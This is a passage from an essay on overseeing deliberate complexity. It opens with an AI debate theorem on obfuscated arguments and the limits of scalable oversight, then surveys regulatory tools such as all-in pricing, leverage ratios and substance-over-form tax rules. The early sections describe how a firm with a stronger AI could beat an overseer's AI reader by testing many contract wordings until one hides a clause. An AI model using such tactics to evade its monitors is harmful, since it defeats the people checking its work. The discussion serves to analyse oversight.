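In the factoring example, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and give each range a 10% chance, which is consistent with its view that the number isn't prime. If the prover picks a range, the estimator is probably wrong about it by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the error again in the next round, the estimator will probably be wrong by only about 1 point. The prover can't find the false claim either, so it has little to gain.

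Similarly, someone reviewing a computer program who can't find a bug can still say where bugs are likely and ask for more tests. An auditor could likewise refuse to approve a valuation that lacks enough supporting evidence, without showing exactly where it is wrong.

### What the theorem proves

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a result about each side. An honest prover can expect a minimum reward on almost all questions, whatever the estimator does:

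honest prover's expected reward ≥ 1 ÷ ρ<sup>d+1</sup>.

For any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that limits the average reward across questions:

prover's average reward ≤ share of questions answered correctly ÷ ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η.

Here d is the number of times the debate divides a claim, ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to small mistakes, and η is a margin that the estimator can reduce with more computation. If ρ is 2 and d is 3, an honest prover can expect a reward of at least 0.0625. A prover that gives the right answer 60% of the time can expect at most 0.0375 plus the margin. With a margin of 0.005, that is at most 0.0425, clearly less than the honest prover's reward.

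The first guarantee holds only if the prover knows the answer to every smaller claim and the argument is stable. In a stable argument, if each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that two-thirds of published studies have found effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most 20%.

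A tax scheme is usually less stable because every step has to work. If a scheme has ten steps, each with a 5% chance of failing, and no two steps fail together, the scheme fails half the time. Here ρ is 10, and each added step raises it. After three rounds, the honest prover's guaranteed reward would be only 1 in 10,000, which is a very weak signal for training an AI.

If the rules assume a lower ρ, an honest prover with a correct but delicate argument may lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method can't distinguish such arguments from false ones. The method would therefore suit a company that supports a valuation with many independent pieces of evidence better than one that relies on a long chain of legal reasoning. For mathematical claims, which are often delicate, the researchers suggest requiring proofs that Lean can check, and using debate for other claims.

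### What the theorem leaves open

The computing needed is manageable only if the prover divides each claim into only a few parts. The formula for the estimator's size includes the factor q × 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of parts. This factor is 128 for two parts but more than 10 billion for ten. Halving the margin η quadruples the computing needed.

The proof shows that a good estimator exists but gives no practical way to build one. Its procedure requires the true answers, which would take an impossible amount of computing to obtain. In practice, developers would have to hope that training finds a good estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments to later work, so the theorem justifies testing the method but not yet relying on it.

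The guarantee against dishonest provers also holds only on average, not for each question. If the human judges make systematic mistakes in the final round, training could reward wrong answers. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier draft, which had defined stability in a way that didn't work.

### If the firm has the stronger AI

The theorem assumes that the estimator can consult AI of the same class as the prover's. Overseers could often meet that condition when they examine a bank or a retailer, because anyone can rent most of the models such firms use. But an AI developer may have a stronger model than any it sells. If its regulator has access only to the models it sells, the theorem offers no protection against an obfuscated argument from the stronger one.

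Formal proofs would still work because a simple program can check a proof from a much more capable author. Legal powers would also remain mostly effective. If a law requires a company to hand over its loan records, the company can't use a better model to argue that they don't exist, though it could hide them among millions of others.

Using AI to read long documents becomes less reliable if the firm knows which model the overseer uses. Suppose the model notices a buried clause in 90% of wordings and misses it in a random 10%. If the firm drafted 50 versions and tested each on its own copy of the model, it would have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one that the model misses, which it could then submit. The overseer's 90% success rate on ordinary contracts would therefore not predict how well it does against this firm.

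The overseer can make this harder by using several models, changing the instructions it gives them and keeping both secret. That helps only if the models miss different things. A firm with a much stronger AI might find wordings that all of them miss, and the overseer's tests would reveal the weakness only if someone had planted a clause of that kind.

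## Which rules work against deliberate complexity?

An overseer who has to read everything a firm writes is at a disadvantage if the firm has the better AI. Some rules reduce how much the overseer has to read. For example, a law can require a seller to add up its own fees, or limit a bank's borrowing regardless of how the bank arranges it.

### All-in prices

The US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) *Trade Regulation Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees* (2025) requires US sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging to show the total price from the start. Since May 12, 2025, a hotel that charges $199 a night plus a mandatory $39 resort fee has had to advertise $238. Splitting the price into more parts no longer makes it harder to compare, because the seller has to add them up. The FTC first proposed a rule covering all industries, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Issues FAQs on Fees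 Rule* (2025).

Sellers can still leave taxes, shipping and optional extras out of the advertised price if they disclose them before asking for payment. To limit abuse, FTC staff guidance treats a fee as compulsory if customers can't reasonably avoid it, if the seller adds it with a pre-ticked box, or if it pays for something any guest would expect, such as towels. Shipping charges must reflect the cost of shipping. A similar rule for computer parts would have stopped the inflated shipping charges on Pricewatch.

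The rule would not stop the hidden fees in Gabaix and Laibson's hotel model, because parking and phone calls are optional. It works best on mandatory charges, like StubHub's ticket fee.

StubHub publicly supported the rule. Ferguson (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, recalls that the company once showed full prices voluntarily but stopped because it was losing out to competitors. But the FTC, which Ferguson chairs, alleged that StubHub's executives delayed complying partly because the National Football League was about to publish its schedule, which brings the site some of its heaviest traffic. FTC staff sent a warning on May 14, 2025, and StubHub fixed the problem by the next day. According to the FTC, StubHub later agreed to pay $10 million in refunds to settle the case, which covered three days of sales. The IRS took much longer with Enron, whose 1996 tax return it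 was still examining in 2003.

Britain banned drip pricing, the practice of adding compulsory fees during checkout, in April 2025. The ban covers most consumer sales, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can impose fines without going to court. Its first fine was £4.2 million against the AA, whose driving schools had left a £3 booking fee out of their advertised prices. The AA also had to refund more than £760,000 to over 80,000 learners, according to Duane Morris' *Driving away drip pricing* (2026). *StubHub stung for nearly £900k* (Young, 2026) reports that the CMA later fined StubHub almost £900,000 and ordered refunds for more than 50,000 fans.

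*Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the CMA had settled seven of the eight pricing cases it opened in November 2025. The remaining case may take longer. In November 2026, the CMA (2026) provisionally found that the ticket site viagogo had also added compulsory costs late in the purchase, and that one of its websites did so until at least July 29, 2026, almost 16 months after the ban began. Viagogo can still contest the finding.

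An older rule gives better evidence of how all-in prices affect a market. In January 2012, the US Department of Transportation made airlines and online travel agents include all taxes in advertised fares. *Hidden Baggage* (Bradley and Feldman, 2020) found that airlines then passed on to passengers roughly 75 cents less of each dollar of tax. If passengers had been bearing all of a $40 tax, they would now bear about $10, and the airline would absorb the other $30 by cutting its pre-tax fare. Demand and revenue also fell on heavily taxed routes, which suggests that passengers had been overlooking the taxes.

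Some Airbnb hosts in London raised their prices when the site began to show full prices, because they had been overlooking their competitors' fees. Airlines watch each other's fares closely, so they probably learned little about their rivals from the rule.

In July 2026, the Department of Transportation proposed weakening its full-fare rule. Southwest Airlines opposed the rule in 2011 but now wants to keep it, according to UCB CCLEJ's *Comment Opposing DOT 2026 Full Fare Rule Rescind* (2026). An airline that competes on low fares has reason to want its rivals to advertise their full prices.

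Making complexity easier to produce with AI would do little to weaken the rules on compulsory fees. A seller could invent a thousand charges but would still have to show the total, which an inspector's software could compare with the price at checkout. Optional extras and fees that depend on later behaviour are harder to cover. Someone opening a bank account doesn't know how often they will be overdrawn, so the bank has no single total to advertise. A regulator could instead make the bank publish what its customers actually paid, as US hospitals now have to do for prices set by a formula.

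### A limit on total borrowing

A leverage ratio sums up a bank's balance sheet in one figure, roughly as an all-in price does for the cost of a ticket. It divides the bank's equity by its total assets, so a higher ratio is safer. The main international rules, the Basel standards, instead weight each asset by its risk, and since the 1990s they have let large banks calculate some of the weights with their own models.

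Suppose a bank has assets of 1,000 and equity of 40, and a new model halves its average risk weight:

| Average risk weight | Risk-weighted assets | Equity ÷ risk-weighted assets | Equity ÷ total assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 8% | 4% |
| 25% | 250 | 16% | 4% |

The bank's risk-weighted ratio has doubled, although its assets and debts have not changed. The bank's supervisor has to check the model to find out whether the new weights are right.

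In a 2012 speech published by the BIS, Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England argued for relying more on the simple leverage ratio. He and his colleague Vasileios Madouros looked at about 100 banks that had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. In the financial crisis, 37 of them failed or needed government intervention. Before the crisis, these banks' risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly from those of the survivors, but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average. An even simpler measure, the market value of a bank's shares relative to its total assets, explained failures about ten times as well as the risk-weighted ratio did.

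Complicated formulas can fail even if nobody manipulates them. Haldane and Madouros fitted a five-factor model of bank failure to random samples of US banks and tested it on other banks. When they fitted it to 100 banks, it predicted worse than any of the five factors alone, and worse than assuming every bank was equally likely to fail. When they fitted it to 1,000 banks, it still did worse than a single measure of liquidity. With so little data, the model had fitted chance patterns in the sample that didn't hold for other banks.

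However, Haldane and Madouros also found that among some 8,500 mostly small US banks, of which 442 failed, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. They suggest that the risks of small banks may be easier to model. Alternatively, some US banks may have responded to their existing minimum leverage ratio by buying riskier assets. If so, the leverage ratio may have predicted failures among the large banks partly because no international rule had yet set a minimum, and it could become less informative under such a rule.

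A crude leverage limit would push banks towards risk. With equity of 40 and a minimum equity-to-assets ratio of 4%, a bank can hold assets of 1,000, whatever they are. If safe government bonds earn 0.2% after funding costs and risky loans earn 2%, the bank makes 2 from the bonds or 20 from the loans. Under a risk-weighted rule, the bonds would use up little or no equity, so the bank would have less reason to avoid them. In *Regulatory complexity and the quest for robust regulation*, a report for the EU's financial stability board, Gai, Kemp and colleagues (2019) cite a warning that a leverage limit penalises safe business such as lending against US government bonds.

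The usual remedy is to apply both a risk-based capital requirement and a simple leverage limit. The Basel standards now include a minimum leverage ratio of 3%, though Gai and colleagues doubt that it constrains many banks. Haldane and Madouros calculated that the largest banks would have needed more than 7% to guard against failure in the crisis. The standards also prevent a bank from using its own models to reduce its capital requirement below 72.5% of what the standard method requires. The BSA, the trade body for Britain's building societies, told a Bank of England review that the leverage ratio should be a cross-check and not a parallel requirement.

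A bank can also exploit the definition of total assets. Lehman's Repo 105 improved its leverage ratio, which a complicated risk model can't affect. One defence is to measure the ratio on more than one day. If a bank hides assets of 50 for the last five days of a 90-day quarter, it reduces its average reported assets for the quarter by less than 3. From 1869, US national banks had to report their accounts on surprise dates, so that they couldn't adjust them for a known reporting day.

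A leverage limit should therefore hold up well against complexity that is easy to add inside a bank, because extra contracts matter only if they change the bank's total exposure. But the limit also gives the bank more reason to move assets into vehicles that are left out of its accounts, so it depends on good rules about which vehicles those accounts must include.

### Judging a deal by its economic effect

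Tax law has the most developed version of substance over form. Under the US economic substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. Enron's Project Teresa would probably have failed this test.

The penalty for failing the test is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the company didn't disclose the relevant facts. A lawyer's opinion is no defence, so the kind of letter that Enron bought would not protect a company from the penalty today.

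But the penalty is too small to deter a company that expects no audit. Suppose a scheme saves 100 in tax. If the IRS catches it, the company repays the 100 and owes a penalty of 40. Ignoring fees and interest, the scheme is worthwhile if

100 × (1 − chance of being caught) > 40 × chance of being caught,

which is true whenever the chance is below 71%. The doctrine makes it easier for the IRS to win a case about a convoluted scheme, but the IRS still has to find the scheme.

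Other countries have passed general anti-avoidance rules, which let the tax authority cancel the benefit of an abusive scheme even if the scheme fits the wording of every specific rule. Britain's 2013 rule applies only if the taxpayer's course of action could not reasonably be regarded as reasonable, and the tax authority must consult an independent panel before using it. Parliament made the rule narrow to protect ordinary tax planning, which leaves many aggressive schemes to other laws.

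Such rules reduce legal certainty. A company that wants to merge two subsidiaries may choose an expensive method over a cheaper one in case a court later rejects the tax saving. It can't easily find out beforehand whether the doctrine applies, because the IRS has generally refused to rule on that in advance. A rule based on form, such as the definition that let data-centre deals escape the risk-retention requirement in 2026, is more predictable but easier to design around.

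Accounting rules have moved in the same direction as tax law. In 2010, the current test of who controls a vehicle and bears its risks replaced numerical tests that firms had learned to get around. That change added about $137 billion of assets to Citigroup's balance sheet alone. In 2011, the US standard-setter also removed the test that Lehman had relied on for Repo 105.

The current test is harder to satisfy with paperwork, but it leaves more to argue about, as with Meta's Louisiana campus.

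A broad rule has an advantage if AI can find thousands of loopholes, because the authorities don't have to close each one with a new law. AI could help companies invent business purposes and produce documents to support them. A change in a company's economic position would be harder to fake, because a real change usually requires someone to put money at risk. Courts would still have to decide each disputed case, which takes a long time.

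### Approved designs and forbidden ones

Regulators can also define a simple product and reward firms that sell it. Since 2019, EU law has given a special label to "simple, transparent and standardised" securitisations. The loans in the pool have to be of a similar type, and the seller has to give investors a model of how the payments work. The pool can't contain other securitisations, which rules out a CDO-squared.

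The reward is a lower capital requirement for banks that buy the product. For the safest claims, the minimum risk weight is 10% with the label and 15% without it. At a standard requirement of 8%, a bank that holds such claims worth 1,000 needs capital of at least 8 if they have the label, or 12 if they don't.

Labels can be wrong if they depend on legal form, as the EU's "non-complex" category did for retail structured products. A label also can't guarantee that the loans are good. Regulators could add stricter standards, such as a published diagram for assigning loans to pools that limits how much a bank can rig the pools.

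Prohibitions have a longer record, including Norway's ban on selling structured products to ordinary investors and France's limit of three features per product. In July 2018, the EU's markets regulator banned the sale to ordinary investors of binary options, which are all-or-nothing bets on a price. Some firms responded by encouraging their customers to register as professionals, whom the ban didn't cover.

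A ban is hardest to enforce when it depends on why a firm did something. The Volcker Rule, part of the US response to the 2008 crisis, bars banks from trading on their own account but lets them trade to serve customers. A bank could make the same purchase for either purpose. Gai and colleagues report that banks created trading strategies that met the rule's numerical tests while violating its spirit, and that some of the trading moved to less regulated hedge funds.

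When complexity is easy to produce, lists of approved products work better than lists of banned ones. If AI can produce 1,000 variants of a banned product, the regulator has to examine each one and extend the ban. If firms can sell only approved designs, all 1,000 stay off the market until someone examines them, and the delay hurts the seller more than the regulator.

Approving designs in advance also delays useful new products. Structured products in Sweden drew cautious households into investing, and a regulator with a short list of approved designs might not have allowed those products. A compromise is to let firms sell unapproved designs to professional investors, although they misjudged complex mortgage securities too.

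### Making the firm explain

A regulator can apply the same idea to any complex structure by refusing an approval, a tax deduction or a lower capital requirement until the firm shows how the structure works. An overseer who can't follow a structure normally leaves it alone, but under this rule the firm loses the benefit.

Some rules against deliberate complexity already exist. After BCCI collapsed, a 1995 EU directive required supervisors to refuse a licence to any bank whose links with other companies would prevent effective supervision. Under that rule, supervisors would have had good reason to refuse BCCI a licence because of its structure.

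Large US banks must also submit "living wills", plans for winding themselves up without a government rescue. In April 2016, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest. Wells Fargo couldn't explain its structure and failed to fix its plan by December, so the regulators barred it from extending that structure by setting up new international banking entities or buying non-bank subsidiaries.

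The main weakness of requiring an explanation is that somebody has to judge it. For example, a bank needs its supervisor's approval to use its own risk models for setting capital requirements, so it has to explain them. But Gai and colleagues cite a study of German banks that found the models systematically underestimated how often borrowers would default. Loans under the models had lower risk weights than other loans but defaulted more often. Gai and colleagues conclude that such models work only as well as supervisors can check them.

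Supervisors can detect some flawed models without understanding every model by comparing banks' models with one another. In 2009, Britain's FSA asked banks how much capital they would hold against the same imaginary portfolio. The Basel Committee, which writes the international standards, did something similar in 2016 and found that banks' models gave significantly different risk weights. If the results differ, some of the models must be wrong, but the comparison won't reveal a mistake that every bank makes.

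An overseer could test a corporate structure in a similar way. After the firm submits its explanation, the overseer could pick a subsidiary at random, ask who would owe what to whom if it failed the next day, and check the answer against the contracts. An explanation written by AI to persuade would not help the firm much if the answers to such questions were wrong.

AI would also make explanations easy to write, so the overseer needs protection from long ones. A regulator could charge applicants for the time its staff spend reading. At $100 an hour, a firm that wants a deduction worth $200,000 would willingly pay $10,000 for a 100-hour review, but it would lose money if it padded the application until the review took 3,000 hours and cost $300,000. Haldane and Madouros make a related case for taxing complexity in banks, because it makes risks harder for everyone else to monitor.

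Fees like these also give a regulator that depends on them a reason to keep applicants happy. A regulator that relies on firms to explain their own business is open to what Weber calls complexity capture.

Honest firms with complicated businesses would suffer as well. A global insurer may need hundreds of companies and could wait months for approval because its reviewers lack the expertise. A small firm may have a sound structure but lack the money to document it. Gai and colleagues describe an existing example, in which new banks lack the years of data needed to use their own models and so face higher capital requirements on some loans than established banks do.

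The harm is smaller if a firm that can't explain itself gets a standard treatment instead of a refusal. A bank without an approved model can still lend, but it uses the regulator's risk weights. Similarly, a company could carry out a tax deal without explaining it and not take the deduction. This works for benefits a firm can do without, but a bank that needs a licence to open has no standard treatment to fall back on.

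### Do complex rules breed complex firms?

Governments may have caused much of the complexity they complain about. The first Basel agreement, in 1988, was 30 pages long, and a bank could work out its capital ratio with pen and paper. The 2010 version ran to 616 pages, and a large bank might need several million calculations, according to a speech published by the BIS. British banks filled in about 150 entries on their regulatory returns in 1974 and more than 7,500 by 2012. The number of regulators also grew, from one for every 11,000 people working in British finance in 1980 to one for every 300 in 2011, but this didn't prevent the financial crisis.

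In *Why simple and robust regulation is the way to reduce financial complexity*, the economist John Kay argues that much of the complexity in finance comes from firms looking for transactions that have the same effect but get more favorable treatment under the rules. He argues that more detailed rules can't end this, and McBarnet's interviews with lawyers support him. Each detail in a rule creates a boundary, and firms can gain by arranging a deal to fall on the right side of it.

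Gai and colleagues describe the result as a race in which complex rules produce complex firms, which then prompt more complex rules. They add that firms may lobby for complicated rules to preserve their advantage over supervisors. But such lobbying is hard to tell apart from honest lobbying, since a firm with an unusual business has good reason to want a rule that fits it.

Complex rules aren't always worse. Barcelona School of Economics' *Understanding the Determinants of Regulatory Complexity* applies the model by Asriyan and colleagues to lawmaking, with legislators as the buyer. Legislators tend to get more complex rules both when they urgently want a change and when they share the drafters' aims, but the rules tend to be worse in the first case and better in the second. A bank capital rule written just after a crisis would fit the first case.

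A simple rule can also grow complicated once firms test it. The idea that banks shouldn't gamble with their own money takes one sentence to state, but regulators had to define gambling before they could enforce it.

In 2025, the US, EU and British governments all promised simpler regulation. In January, President Trump told federal agencies to identify ten rules to repeal for every new one. In February, the European Commission began a series of "omnibus" proposals, starting with companies' sustainability reporting, and in June it proposed easing the rules on securitisation. Britain announced in March that it would cut the administrative cost of regulation by a quarter.

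A shorter rulebook doesn't necessarily make firms easier to oversee. Passador argues in *Beyond Deregulation Simplification as Institutional Design* that simplification usually moves complexity instead of removing it, and that the question to ask is "simpler for whom?" In January 2025, for example, the IRS began to require disclosure of certain deals in which related partners shift tax basis from one asset to another, the same kind of benefit that Project Teresa was meant to produce. In April it announced it would withdraw the requirement. That saves companies some paperwork, but the IRS will have to find the deals itself.

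US bank regulators eased the leverage limit for the largest banks in November 2025, mainly because it discouraged them from holding government bonds. The change answers the objection that crude limits penalise safe assets, but it also makes supervisors rely more on risk-weighted ratios, which are harder to check.

The October 2026 cuts to ghost rates in US insurers' price files are more promising because they give people comparing prices less to search through.
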